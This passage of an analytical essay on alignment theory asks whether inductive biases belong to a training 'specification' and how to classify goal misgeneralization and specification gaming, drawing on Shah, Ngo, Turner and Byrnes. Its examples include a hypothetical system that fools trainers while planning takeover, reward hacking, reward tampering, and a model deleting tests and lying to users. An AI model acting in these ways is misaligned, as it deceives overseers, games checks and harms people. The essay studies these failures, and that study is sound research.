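This penalty also expresses a prior, meaning a judgement about which parameters are plausible before any data come in. Bayes' rule gives the probability of parameters θ after seeing data D. In logarithms, it becomes

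−log p(θ | D) = −log p(D | θ) − log p(θ) + constant

The first term on the right is a standard loss function, which is small if the parameters explain the data well. The second depends on the prior p(θ). If the prior for each parameter is a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero with variance σ², then −log p(θ) equals ‖θ‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant, which is weight decay with λ = 1/σ². The heavier penalty on b in the example corresponds to a prior with a quarter of the variance, which makes large values of b less plausible before any data is seen.

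A defender of the standard view could reply that designers write weight decay into the objective deliberately, whereas most inductive biases arise unintentionally. However, designers can get the same result without writing a penalty. Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, analyse a single artificial neuron, which adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through a fixed function. They prove that if this function is strictly increasing and training in infinitesimally small steps reaches a perfect fit, the neuron's final weights are the closest to their starting values of any that fit the data perfectly.

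The toy agent is such a neuron. If training starts at a = b = 0 with no penalty, it ends at a = b = 0.5, just as it did with the equal penalty. If it starts at a = 0.6 and b = 0, both numbers rise by 0.2 and training ends at a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, just as it did with the unequal penalty. A designer who adds a penalty term can therefore end up with the same agent as one who chooses different starting values. It seems arbitrary to say that only the first designer specified how much weight the agent should give to coins.

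The size of the training steps can also act as a penalty, as Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, showed. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss E fastest:

θ_{n+1} = θ_n − h∇E(θ_n)

The gradient ∇E gives the direction and steepness of the slope, and h sets the step size. With infinitely small steps, the parameters would follow a smooth path, dθ/dt = −∇E. After a time h, that path leads to

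θ − h∇E + (h²/2)H∇E + …

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of E. A real step stops at θ − h∇E and so misses the third term. Barrett and Dherin therefore looked for a different loss whose smooth path would match the real steps more closely. Because H∇E is half the gradient of ‖∇E‖², the loss they needed was

Ẽ(θ) = E(θ) + (h/4)‖∇E(θ)‖²

A designer who writes only E thus trains roughly as if the loss also penalized steep slopes, and larger steps make the penalty stronger. When many parameter settings fit the data perfectly, the penalty can change which one training reaches, because it changes the path. It doesn't change which settings fit perfectly, since the slope is zero at a minimum. Barrett and Dherin illustrated this with a model that predicts y as a·b·x, trained on one data point. Any a and b whose product is y/x fit perfectly, and larger steps led to solutions with a smaller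 a² + b².

They also added the penalty to the loss explicitly, with a strength they chose, and found that it improved an image classifier's accuracy on new images. So designers can move this bias out of the optimizer and into the written objective, which makes the boundary between the two look less important. But the formula is an approximation that holds for moderate step sizes, and Barrett and Dherin derived it for training that uses all the data at every step. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) extends the analysis to the more common practice of using a small random batch at each step.

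A different optimizer can even reverse the effect. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) contains a similar analysis of Adam and RMSProp, two popular optimizers that adapt the step size to each parameter. The corresponding term uses a different measure of the gradient's size and depends on the optimizer's settings and the stage of training. It typically hinders the reduction of the gradient instead of encouraging it. Two teams with identical rewards, data and networks may therefore train under nearly opposite penalties because they chose different optimizers.

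Researchers can also estimate such terms from a trained network, as Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) did in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*. They assume that the trained parameters minimize the loss L plus an unknown penalty R. At that minimum the two gradients cancel, so ∇R = −∇L. They can calculate ∇L, propose a general form for R and fit it so that its gradient matches −∇L.

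They tested this on early stopping, the practice of ending training before the loss has stopped falling. In linear regression (fitting a straight-line relationship), theory predicts that stopping after t steps of size η is equivalent to a quadratic penalty. For a single parameter, its strength is

Λ = s / ((1 − ηs)^−t − 1)

where s measures how much the input varies. If ηs = 0.01, the penalty is about 0.58s after 100 steps but only 0.007s after 500, so a decision about when to stop is also a decision about how strongly to favour small parameters. Rudoler and colleagues recovered the predicted penalties for a regression with ten parameters. When they trained without early stopping and added a simplified version of the estimated penalty instead, they got the same parameters. They also recovered Barrett and Dherin's coefficient.

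### Biases that no penalty can express

Not every inductive bias works this way. Vardi and Shamir found a counterexample in a single neuron that uses ReLU, the most common fixed function, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. They proved that if training from zero always ends at the perfect fit with the lowest value of some function R of the neuron's weights, then R must be constant except possibly at zero. Such an R would have the same value for all nonzero weights, so it couldn't explain why training ends at one perfect fit rather than another.

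In one of their examples, the neuron has three weights and three training examples, and a number γ affects only the third example. Setting γ to 1, 2 or 5 does not change which weights fit perfectly, but training ends with the third weight at about −0.04, −0.11 or −0.21 respectively. If R explained where training ended, all three end points would have to have the lowest R among the same perfect fits, so R would have to be equal at all three. Vardi and Shamir extend this reasoning to all nonzero weights.

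An approximate description is still possible. Vardi and Shamir prove that the final weight vector is at most twice as long as that of the shortest perfect fit, so training favours small weights, though imprecisely. An exact description would be possible if R could also depend on the training data, but that description could be useless. They note that R could be 0 for whatever parameters training returns and 1 for all others.

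The whole-setup view becomes trivial if the specification can include a penalty that favours whatever the training run produces, because every training run then meets its specification. The view works only if designers can describe the inductive biases independently of the result, as they can with weight decay or step size.

Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, may be an intermediate case. In theory, dropout in linear models acts as a data-dependent penalty on large parameters. Rudoler and colleagues tried to fit a simple penalty on squared parameters to networks that had learned with dropout to recognize handwritten digits. The penalty accounted for only a small part of dropout's effect, and networks retrained with it instead of dropout did not perform the same on new images. This result is weaker than Vardi and Shamir's proof because a more complicated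 penalty might work better.

Designers may not learn much about goals even from a bias with an exact formula. In the toy agent, one number stood for the coin and the other for the wall, so a designer could penalize interest in walls. A real network has no parameter labeled "wall". Its designers can penalize large parameters or steep slopes, but to use these penalties as instructions about coins, they would have to know which goals need large parameters. The formulas are good evidence that the choice of optimizer can have the same effect as a written objective, but much weaker evidence that designers understand what they are asking for when they choose the optimizer.

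### Christiano's proposal to correct the prior

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argued in 2020 that designers should take responsibility for this choice. Among the networks that fit the data, training might favor the one with the smallest parameters, the one easiest for the optimizer to find, or the one that copes best with dropout. Christiano saw no reason for any of these preferences to resemble what a thoughtful person would believe after studying the same data, and concluded that neural networks use the wrong prior. *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains that "prior" here amounts to a network's inductive biases.

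Christiano had two main worries about the wrong prior. The first was that, on questions whose answers people cannot check, a model might not learn to answer accurately but to give whatever answer would look best to its overseers, like the code-labelling system that Friedl and colleagues describe. A bias towards simplicity may favour this policy if it is simpler than answering accurately. The second was that a model with an unrelated goal might make good predictions only while doing so served that goal.

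*Notes on Learning the Prior* attributes the first worry mostly to outer misalignment, because nobody can write an objective that rewards accuracy on uncheckable questions, and the second to inner misalignment. But it traces the danger in both cases to the network's inductive biases. This supports the whole-setup view in one respect, because a designer who corrected the prior would address both kinds of failure at once.

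To correct the prior, Christiano proposed putting human judgement in its place. Suppose D is a set of labelled examples and D* is a different set that needs labels. Let Z be some background material that a person can read, such as a few pages of assumptions and rules of thumb. People judge how plausible Z is in itself, and they also predict the label y for an example x on the assumption that Z is true. The designers then look for the Z that maximizes

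log Prior(Z) + Σ log p(y | x, Z)

with the sum running over the examples in D. Finally, people use the best Z to label a random sample of D*, and a network learns to imitate them on the rest. The network still has to generalize, but only from a random sample to other examples of the same kind. People have already done the harder work of carrying lessons from D to D*.

Apart from its sign, this is the formula behind weight decay, with a human judgement in place of the Gaussian. In CoinRun, one candidate for Z might be "reaching the coin earns points" and another "reaching the end earns points". Both predict the ordinary training rewards equally well, so the sum is the same for both and only the prior separates them. If people consider the first nine times as plausible as the second, it remains nine times as plausible however many ordinary levels they add. An inductive bias of this kind would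 be a specification in a straightforward sense, because people would have written it down and could say what it meant.

No one has shown how to do this for a powerful system. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, which explains a simplified version of the idea, describes it as more a research proposal than an algorithm. Beth Barnes, who worked on it with Christiano, said in a 2021 interview that they had no version in mind that seemed likely to work, though the direction seemed right. The network that imitates people's labels also has its own inductive biases, so two architectures would still give slightly different answers.

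The greatest difficulty is the size of Z. If Z were a few pages of notes, the system would be limited to roughly what a person could work out with them, so a competitive system would need a much larger Z, perhaps a whole library. Christiano first hoped another network could represent this library and present it to people in small pieces, but he later came to think Z would have to reflect the structure of the network it was meant to replace. The researcher Geoffrey Irving thought Z would probably end up being a network's parameters, in which case people would have to judge the plausibility of millions of numbers without being able to interpret them.

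## The view that many failures fit neither category

Rohin Shah, the lead author of the 2022 definition of goal misgeneralization, argued in January 2023 that many failures can't be classified as either faulty specification or faulty learning. The two views described so far disagree about where to draw the line between these categories, but both assume that the line exists. Part of Shah's evidence was a small quiz in which alignment researchers contradicted themselves.

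### The pull-request quiz

The quiz concerned an imaginary AI system that writes pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Human programmers check each pull request and merge it if it is useful, and the system gets a reward for each merge. During training, their judgement is always correct. After deployment, the system builds "human farms", where it forces people to spend all day merging pull requests that only add useless print statements.

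In a second version of the story, which is otherwise the same, the system noticed that it was in training. It wrote useful pull requests to trick the programmers into thinking it was helpful, while already planning to take over the world and build the farms.

Shah asked more than ten full-time alignment researchers whether each version was outer misalignment, inner misalignment or ambiguous. Most called the first version outer, and almost all called the second inner. But the second version only adds information to the first. If that information makes the failure clearly inner, someone who hasn't heard it should answer "inner" or "ambiguous".

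Shah suspected that the researchers were responding to how each story was told. The first describes only the training process and the outcome, which makes the training seem at fault, whereas the second describes the system's reasoning. Most failures of this kind involve both a training process that produces a bad system and a system that then does harm. The researchers may instead have counted all deliberate deception as inner misalignment. Even then, they should have called the first version ambiguous, because it doesn't rule out deception.

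The quiz is weak evidence because the group was small and, Shah reports, people changed their minds fairly quickly once they discussed the question. One commenter pointed out that a quiz with two main options and two stories encourages people to give one answer of each kind. Another had reached the majority's answers without contradiction, judging the first version ambiguous but probably outer. That commenter counted both the training distribution and the reward on the outer side, much as Wentworth had. Shah doubted that more than one person in the quiz shared this reading.

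### Three ways of sorting failures

Shah considered three definitions, since a careful definition might work better than intuition. Each can give consistent answers to the quiz, but only after someone makes a choice that the facts of the story don't determine.

Sorting failures by objective relies on the ideal, design and revealed objectives. If the pull-request system's design objective were the quality of a change as a programmer judges it, the farms would be an inner failure, because the print statements are useless. The design objective could instead be the probability that a programmer merges the change, which would make the farms an outer failure, because the people there do merge the changes. Both objectives fit every reward in training. Choosing between them requires saying what reward the designers would have given on a farm, and there is more than one sensible answer. CoinRun avoids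 this problem because a program calculates its reward, and people agree on what that program would do if the coin were elsewhere.

Sorting by generalization classifies a failure by the feedback the system actually received. The failure is outer if the feedback was bad, and inner if the feedback was good but the system still went wrong. The result depends on what counts as good feedback. If good feedback only has to reward good pull requests and not bad ones, both versions of the story are inner failures. If it must also withhold reward from good pull requests written for bad reasons, the second version is an outer failure, because the programmers rewarded work that was meant to deceive them. Almost everyone in the quiz had given the opposite answer.

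Shah saw a practical advantage in this second method because it helps identify the right fix. Developers can address bad feedback by improving it, and bad generalization by using more varied training data or otherwise changing how the system generalizes. Sorting failures by objective can lead developers to a useless fix. If a reward function is wrong only in situations that never came up in training, correcting it produces exactly the same system.

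A commenter generalized this point, arguing that it makes no sense to classify a failure by a reward the system never received, because that reward can't have influenced the system. The objection applies even though designers often know what the reward would have been, since they can run the reward function or ask the raters. Shah agreed. The two imaginary CoinRun teams with identical agents and different rules illustrate the problem.

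The objection is right that the unused part of a reward function, the rewards it would give in situations absent from training, doesn't explain the failure. But that part helps predict whether more training would fix it. For example, extra levels with the coin elsewhere will tend to teach the agent to seek the coin if the rule gives points for the coin, but to ignore it if the rule gives points for the coin's usual place.

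Sorting failures by root cause means deciding whether each was due mainly to incorrect rewards or to inductive biases. This suits mixed cases, but often no single cause stands out. *My preferred framings for reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation* (2023), written by a newcomer to the field, lists several causes for the CoinRun failure: the training levels, an algorithm that may have settled on one strategy too soon, and a reward function that could have included a bonus for speed. The bonus probably wouldn't have helped, because on ordinary levels an agent that runs right would earn it just as easily as one that seeks the coin. In another example, hiders in a game of hide-and-seek exploited a glitch to throw away a ramp that the seekers needed. People usually blame the reward, but the designers could also have fixed the glitch. One reader objected that a list of causes doesn't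 help with planning, because it doesn't divide AI safety into problems that people could solve separately.

Shah advised against sorting arbitrary failures into outer and inner. Some cases remain clear, and Shah still calls the boat race specification gaming and CoinRun goal misgeneralization. For the rest, the distinction is more useful for organizing a plan. Designers would decide what good feedback is and build a process to provide it. They would then look for new situations in which the system would act badly, and fix the failures by adding those situations to the training or by changing the architecture, which also changes the inductive bias. Under this plan, the designers are responsible for inductive bias whether or not anyone calls it part of the specification.

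### How raters would have scored a refusal

InstructGPT, a real system, raises a similar difficulty. OpenAI used human ratings to train this instruction-following language model to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet it would give detailed advice on how to rob a grocery store. This looks like goal misgeneralization, because the model competently does something its raters should have marked down.

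However, the raters had instructions to put helpfulness above the other two aims during training, so they might have scored this advice highly. In that case it would be specification gaming. Shah and colleagues asked the researchers who had built InstructGPT, who guessed that some raters would have scored such answers high and others low.

One way to decide is to ask whether the raters would have preferred a polite refusal. If they would have, the advice is goal misgeneralization, and otherwise it is specification gaming. OpenAI could in principle have found out by showing refusals to its raters. This makes the case easier than the human farms, where there is no established way of rating to consult. But if the raters disagree, the label depends on whose ratings count and how one combines them. Shah and colleagues expect such questions to become harder as systems grow more complex, because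 people will have more trouble summarizing the feedback a system received and working out the feedback it would have received.

### Ngo's measure of degree

Richard Ngo had already suggested a way to classify failures without such hypothetical ratings. *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022) begins with the score test, but Ngo notes that the test becomes vague when a new environment is very different from the training environment, because there may be many reasonable ways to extend the reward function to it. The choice of extension doesn't affect how the system behaves in the new environment, because no training takes place there. Its behaviour depends on the rewards in training and on how it generalizes from them, which Ngo attributes to inductive biases.

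Both factors contribute to everything the system does, so Ngo proposed asking how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the misbehaviour. Ngo gives no formula, but if r stands for the rewards that the system received and r′ for an alternative set, the idea is roughly

d = min ‖r′ − r‖, taken over every r′ that would have prevented the misbehaviour

If correcting a few ratings would have prevented the bad goal, the failure is clearly outer. If the inductive biases were so strong that even large changes to the rewards would hardly have helped, the failure is clearly inner. Between these extremes, the failure is outer to the extent that different rewards could have prevented it. Ngo suggests that researchers might estimate this extent with methods that trace a model's outputs back to particular training examples.

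For InstructGPT, this replaces a question about hypothetical raters with one that an experiment could answer. If giving higher scores to a modest number of refusals would have stopped the model from giving the advice about robbery, the failure lies near the outer end of the scale.

CoinRun is a harder case for Ngo's measure. On ordinary levels, no choice of rewards clearly favours the coin over the end of the level, because the agent reaches both together. The distance d is therefore very large, and the failure counts as strongly inner. Yet the inductive bias towards running right was weak, since a few randomly placed coins usually overrode it. The rewards couldn't separate the two goals because of how the levels were designed, and Ngo's measure doesn't count the levels separately. If designers may change the levels as well as the rewards, a small change prevents the failure. The measure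 makes the answer a matter of degree, but somebody still has to decide which of the designers' choices to vary, which is the original dispute about what the specification includes.

Ngo accepts that the labels will shift over time. Rewards now generally depend on a system's behavior. If researchers learn to base them on a network's internal activity as well, better rewards could prevent more failures, so more failures would count as outer. Ngo considers this an advantage because outer failures are easier to see and therefore to fix. For systems that keep learning after deployment, Ngo asks how many updates new rewards would need to correct a bad goal. It might take 10 or 100,000, and Ngo sees no need to draw a boundary between them.

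Some failures don't belong anywhere on this scale. Suppose an agent learns to hack the hardware that calculates its reward. Ngo thinks neither label fits and puts such "tampering failures" in a category of their own.

### Rewards as tools

Alex Turner questioned an assumption behind all these schemes, that a reward function should express what the designers want. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022) compares a loss function to a chisel. During training, the loss function produces a series of small updates to the network, each of which changes how the network will behave in new situations. Turner argues that the loss function doesn't need to resemble the designers' goal, just as a chisel doesn't need to resemble the statue.

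Animal trainers already work this way. To teach a dog to stand on its hind legs, a trainer may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. This rule misstates what the trainer wants, because a dog could go on earning treats without ever standing up, but it works as a stage in the training. On Turner's argument, therefore, whether CoinRun's reward function was "correct" matters less than how it affected the network in combination with those levels and that optimizer.

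This resembles the whole-setup view, since it gives the reward no special status among the designers' choices. But Turner doesn't call the whole setup a specification either. Turner would rather designers describe the kind of thinking they want in the network, then work out which training would produce it.

Turner also cites humans as evidence. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade is not pursuing the rewards that once shaped his loyalty to his friends. If people's values came from reinforcement in the brain but aren't aimed at it, then the usual definition counts human values as inner alignment failures. A definition that does so seems a poor guide to building systems that share those values. Turner estimates that this evidence is worth about one bit, enough to double the odds against the usual scheme, and acknowledges that people and AI systems have different inductive biases.

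Treating reward as a chisel that shapes a model's values is useful only if designers can predict its effects, and they know much more about writing reward functions than about the values those functions produce. Turner concedes this, and accepts treating training as a search for high reward in simple cases such as chess, where designers can reward winning. Some experimental evidence supports looking beyond the reward. Azarbal and colleagues found in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) that a model can learn to cheat more from training examples whose final answers are all honest.

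*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) merges the two failures in another way. It describes the alignment problem as a gap between what designers want and the stand-in they train the system on. A model might fail to do what designers want because it exploits a weak evaluation or because it doesn't generalize beyond the tests it was given, and the paper proposes treating all of alignment as a generalization problem.

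Teams that build AI systems have to divide up the work, and one proposal is to agree in advance which problems the reward function must handle and which the rest of the training process must handle. Suppose a system earns rewards for answering questions correctly, and it kidnaps people and makes them ask easy ones. The reward function seems right for a narrow question-answering task, which suggests an inner failure. But the designers want to penalize kidnapping and the reward function doesn't, which suggests an outer failure. If they had assigned preventing kidnapping to either the reward function or the rest of the training process, the label would be clear.

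Such an agreement settles who should have acted without identifying a fix that would have worked. If no kidnapping occurs in training, a penalty for kidnapping has no effect on what a system learns, unless the system consults the reward function when it plans. A team could therefore attribute the problem to the reward function, add a flawless penalty, and still train a system that kidnaps.

### Byrnes's case for keeping the categories

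Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, keeps both categories by considering only the rewards a system actually received. In outer misalignment, the system did the wrong thing and received a reward, or did the right thing and received a penalty. In inner misalignment, it did the right thing for the wrong reasons and received a reward, or did the wrong thing for the right reasons and received a penalty.

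Under this definition, both versions of the pull-request story are inner failures, because the system never earned a reward in training for behaviour that the programmers didn't want. Applying the definition doesn't require imagining ratings from a human farm. It also helps designers decide what to change. If a reward already matches the wanted behaviour exactly, any other behaviour-based reward will make things worse, so the designers should change something else, such as the training environment.

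Shah acknowledged that Byrnes's definition is the same as his own method of sorting failures by generalization, except that it settles a choice his method leaves open. He still objected that most real failures are a mixture. Training often includes some bad feedback, and the definition doesn't specify how much is needed for a failure to count as outer.

A 2025 argument about OpenAI's model o3 showed both the value and the limits of the definition. Users reported that o3 lied and cheated, and many called this "reward hacking", another name for specification gaming. In *steve2152's Shortform*, a thread of short posts, Byrnes objected that o3 receives no reward while it works for a user. Specification gaming in training might explain the behaviour if cheating had earned rewards there. But OpenAI might have made cheating impossible in training, and the training might still have made the model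 ruthless about getting results, which then led it to cheat elsewhere. Outsiders couldn't tell which had happened. Others replied that Anthropic had traced similar cheating in one of its models to reward hacking in training, and that OpenAI had suggested a similar cause. Byrnes became more sympathetic to that explanation, but still thought it wrong to say that o3 "reward-hacked" a customer's task.

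Part of this disagreement was about which specification people meant. One participant wanted "specification gaming" to cover any behaviour that satisfies the letter of a request but not its purpose, including a request typed by a user. Byrnes replied with an example in which a user writes "Please debug this code. Don't cheat" and the model deletes the tests. The model has disobeyed the user's specification, so it can hardly be gaming it, but the same deletion might have earned a reward in training.

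In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes adds a distinction for systems that continue to learn. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system's motivations go wrong because training fails to update them, and specification gaming occurs when training does update them but makes them worse. The CoinRun agent fits the first description because training never corrected it about coins in other places, while the boat fits the second because it was steadily rewarded for circling.

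Byrnes's categories assume that rewards depend only on visible behaviour or the state of the world. *The technical alignment problem*, a chapter that Byrnes revised in January 2026, says that the division sometimes breaks down if rewards also depend on what the system is thinking. This is a significant limitation because Byrnes advises against rewarding behaviour alone, which he believes will always produce badly misaligned systems in the brain-like designs that the chapter discusses.

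The chapter also describes a case where the two categories work poorly even with ordinary rewards. In the designs Byrnes considers, the system judges its plans by a learned estimate of future reward, and inner alignment means that this estimate is accurate. A perfectly accurate estimate would give a very high value to a plan to hack the reward signal, so a perfectly inner-aligned system would hack it. An estimate that undervalued the plan would be safer, but it would count as inner misalignment. Byrnes advises setting the two categories aside here and asking whether each update brings the system's estimates closer to what its designers intended.

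## Whether the definition survives a wider notion of specification

Training turns the designers' choices into a policy, and one formula can hold everything that influences the result:

π = T(s, D, B, ρ)

Here s is the scoring function and D is the collection of training situations. B is the sources of inductive bias, such as the network's structure, the optimizer, the step size and the range from which training draws its starting values. The random seed ρ fixes whatever the designers leave to chance, including the actual starting values. T is the training process run with these inputs, and π is the policy it produces.

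The three readings of "specification" differ in how many of these ingredients they include, and each suggests its own test of whether a policy satisfies the specification. The toy agent that values a situation at a·coin + b·wall shows how much the tests differ:

| Specification | A policy satisfies it if | Toy agents that satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback-only: s | it does as well as possible by s in every situation, seen or unseen | a = 1, b = 0 |
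| Feedback-and-data: s and D | it does as well as possible by s in the training situations | every pair with a + b = 1 |
| Whole-setup: s, D and B | the setup produces it for some random seed | a between 0.4 and 0.6, with b = 1 − a |

The first row follows from levels that never occur in training, where an agent reaches the coin without the wall or the wall without the coin. The rule gives 1 point for the coin and nothing for the wall, so the first case requires a = 1 and the second requires b = 0. In training, the agent always reaches the coin and the wall together, so the only requirement is that a + b = 1.

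For the third row, suppose the designers add no penalty and the seed picks starting values a₀ and b₀ between −0.1 and 0.1. Training raises both numbers equally until they add up to 1, so it ends at

a = 1/2 + (a₀ − b₀)/2, b = 1/2 − (a₀ − b₀)/2

The starting values a₀ and b₀ differ by at most 0.2, so a ends within 0.1 of one half. Training would produce the intended agent only if a₀ exceeded b₀ by 1, and no seed gives a difference that large.

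Adding the data makes the specification easier to satisfy, because a policy no longer has to do well outside training. Adding the biases makes it harder again, and the intended agent now fails. With s and D alone, the intended goal was underspecified, because the intended agent was one of many that passed. Including B makes the goal misspecified, even though the training hasn't changed, because the designers have then in effect asked for an agent that cares about walls as much as coins, apart from a little random variation.

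### How goal misgeneralization becomes empty

On the standard definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when a system learns the wrong goal despite a correct specification. Suppose a specification is correct if the designers want every policy that satisfies it. On the whole-setup reading, a policy satisfies the specification if training produces it. So if training produces a bad policy, the specification was incorrect, and goal misgeneralization is impossible by definition.

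Chance and bugs are exceptions only under a narrower notion of specification. If a setup produced a good agent with 999 seeds out of 1,000 and a bad one with the last, it would be reasonable to call the setup correct and the last run unlucky. But designers can choose the seed too, so someone could add the seed, ρ, to the specification. A bug might make the optimizer do something the designers never intended, but someone could define the specification as the code that actually ran, including the bug.

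Under this wider notion of specification, the design objective always matches the revealed objective, so every failure is a mismatch between the ideal and design objectives. The boat that circled for points and the agent that ran past the coin then fall into the same category. Ngo complained that Wentworth's argument had nearly this effect, but Wentworth still allowed for a separate kind of failure, in which the optimizer misses a better policy. The wider notion counts that as a specification failure too, because the specification includes the optimizer.

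The argument is valid, but it applies to the phrase "correct specification", which Shah and colleagues' formal definition does not rely on. Their conditions compare a system's abilities and behaviour with the goal that s sets, so whether they hold does not depend on whether the network counts as part of the specification. The same is true of a definition that requires only correct training feedback. A researcher can therefore adopt the whole-setup reading and still distinguish CoinRun from the boat race, but must give up the claim that CoinRun was not a specification failure.

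### Standards and causes

A critic might reply that the whole-setup reading misuses the word "specification", because a specification should be a standard for judging a result, whereas s, D and B together are a list of the result's causes.

The philosopher of computing Raymond Turner (2020), in *Computational Intention*, draws the relevant distinction. (He is not the Alex Turner who compared loss functions to chisels.) His example is the definition of the greatest common divisor: z is the greatest common divisor of x and y if it divides both and no larger number does. By itself this is a piece of mathematics. It becomes a specification only when someone gives it "normative governance" over a program, which means treating it as the standard the program has to meet. A program P meets it if

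∀x, y, z: P(x, y, z) → Gcd(x, y, z)

In words, whenever P returns z for the inputs x and y, z is their greatest common divisor.

Now suppose someone finds the same program on a piece of paper, runs it on a few inputs and guesses that it computes greatest common divisors. The definition hasn't changed, but this person is using it as a theory of the program. If the program returns 3 for 12 and 18 instead of 6, it disagrees with the definition. Someone using the definition as a specification would then repair the program, whereas the person who found the program would revise the guess.

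Turner's test can be applied to CoinRun. When the agent ran past the coin, nobody decided that they had wanted it to run right all along. Koch and colleagues tried to fix the behavior by changing the levels while keeping the reward rule. By Turner's test, the rule was the specification, and the levels were part of what the designers adjusted to meet it. They could have adjusted the network or the optimizer for the same purpose. The statement that the agent "wants to go right" is a theory, because researchers would drop it if the agent started doing something else.

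The boat race fits the feedback-only view less well, because its designers would keep their wish to win races and rewrite the reward. But Turner's account covers this case too. A draft specification begins as a theory of what the clients want, and interviews may show it to be wrong. Once people settle on it, they use it to judge the software, and it has, in a phrase Turner takes from Wittgenstein, "hardened into a rule". The boat's designers settled on a specification that misdescribed their own wishes, and the boat met it, which is specification gaming. In CoinRun, the specification described the designers' wishes correctly but the agent failed to meet it, which is goal misgeneralization. Turner's account therefore distinguishes the two without counting optimizers as specifications.

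The 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* describes a computing system as a series of levels: an intention, a specification, an algorithm, a program, machine code and the physical execution. Each level sets the standard for the one below, so a program is also a specification for the machine that runs it. The code for a network and its optimizer is therefore a standard too, and a training run fails to meet it if a faulty chip corrupts an update.

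The training code is a standard for the training run, but a run can meet it perfectly and still produce an agent with the wrong goal. The code is closer to a method for constructing the agent than to a specification of it. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry distinguishes the two because a specification does not include a method for producing what it specifies.

Usage alone can't settle the dispute. Partridge and Galton (1995), in *The Specification of 'Specification'*, found that the word has various overlapping meanings, but no generally agreed one that survives close scrutiny. Not everyone accepts Turner's picture, either. Rapaport (2019), in *Syntax, Semantics, and Computer Programs*, denies that programs need purposes. That would not help the whole-setup view much, since a training run without a purpose could not go wrong.

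### Kripke's machine argument

The philosopher Saul Kripke gave a more general reason why a list of causes can't also serve as a standard. He was criticizing theories that explain the mind by comparing the brain to a computer, but his point about machines doesn't depend on that criticism. Burgess (2016) explains the point in *Kripke on Functionalism*, using the transcript of a 1984 lecture.

Suppose people use a machine to multiply. Let N be a number larger than the number of particles in the visible universe, and let "nultiplication" be the operation that gives the ordinary product for inputs below N and zero otherwise. Nobody will ever enter numbers that large, so all the machine's actual answers fit both operations. What makes it a machine for multiplication rather than nultiplication?

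The machine's physical make-up does not determine whether it is supposed to multiply or nultiply. What it would do with larger numbers doesn't settle the question, because a real machine has limited storage and eventually breaks down, so its behavior would match neither operation. Saying that it would give the product if it never malfunctioned assumes what needs explaining, since to malfunction is to fail to do what one is supposed to do. A machine that returns zero for enormous inputs is malfunctioning if it is supposed to multiply, but working if it is supposed to nultiply. People rarely notice the problem because they know what the machine's designers intended, but there would be no such intention if the same machine had fallen from the sky.

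A training setup is in the same position as the machine. The rewards on ordinary CoinRun levels fit both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the wall. The setup would produce an agent that runs to the right, but asking what it would produce if it generalized properly already assumes that one of these goals is the right one. Designers can use the formula T(s, D, B, ρ) to predict which agent they will get, but they need something outside the formula to say that it is the wrong agent. This also applies to supporters of the whole-setup view, who call CoinRun misspecified because they know that the designers wanted the agent to get the coin.

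Kripke's argument is also a problem for the feedback-only view. A reward function is a program on a machine too, and something in it counts as a fault only because its designers meant it to reward something in particular. In his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, Kripke went further and questioned whether even a person's mental history could show that they meant addition rather than a different operation that has given the same results in every case so far.

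The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives a partial answer from the philosopher David Pears, that people show they take something as a standard by using it as one, which includes being able to justify their verdicts by it. Researchers used the coin rule this way when they moved the coin and counted running past it as failure. This won't satisfy a determined sceptic, but it distinguishes the reward rule from the optimizer, since nobody checked the agent's behaviour against the optimizer.

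*Kripke on functionalism and automata* offers a more direct reply. It defends the standard account of what it is for a physical system to compute a function, and argues that the account can meet Kripke's criticism without circularity. If so, there is a fact about which function a machine computes, though it may not be the function anyone wanted.

### Whether software can malfunction

A supporter of the whole-setup view can accept all this and reply that the emptiness is harmless. Some philosophers have reached a similar conclusion about ordinary software, but they don't think that all software works.

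In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015) compare software with objects such as starter motors. A starter motor with a few missing teeth is defective because it starts the car less reliably than other motors of its type. Copies of a program don't differ in this way, because if the hardware works, every copy does what the shared code determines. Suppose a programmer means to write a program that multiplies x by y but writes one that adds them. Given 3 and 4, every copy returns 7. Floridi and colleagues would judge each copy against x + y, and by that measure it works perfectly. The error is in the design, and the designer is responsible for it.

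The CoinRun agent seems to fit this pattern. Every copy runs past the coin because of its parameters, which the training code determined. By the same reasoning, nothing malfunctioned and the only error was in the design. That error is still real, and someone who wanted coins has a legitimate complaint, just as a customer who needed 12 and got 7 does. Someone who holds the whole-setup view can therefore accept that all these failures occurred while classifying none of them as goal misgeneralization.

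But this comparison does not give the whole-setup view enough support. Floridi and colleagues can call the design wrong because they keep it separate from a functional specification, which still calls for multiplication. They treat code as part of the design, and a network and an optimizer would belong there too. Their paper is therefore a good precedent for calling CoinRun a design failure, which makes the designers responsible for the network without making the network a standard, but not for calling the design itself the specification.

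Fresco and Primiero's *Miscomputation*, which classifies the errors that arise in designing and running computing systems, also fits the feedback-and-data reading. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their scheme distinguishes "mistakes", such as contradictory requirements, from "failures", which at the level of the specification include a design that is incomplete given what people wanted from it. A specification can therefore be faulty because it is incomplete, even if nothing in it is false. This fairly describes a correct reward rule combined with levels that never separate the coin from the wall.

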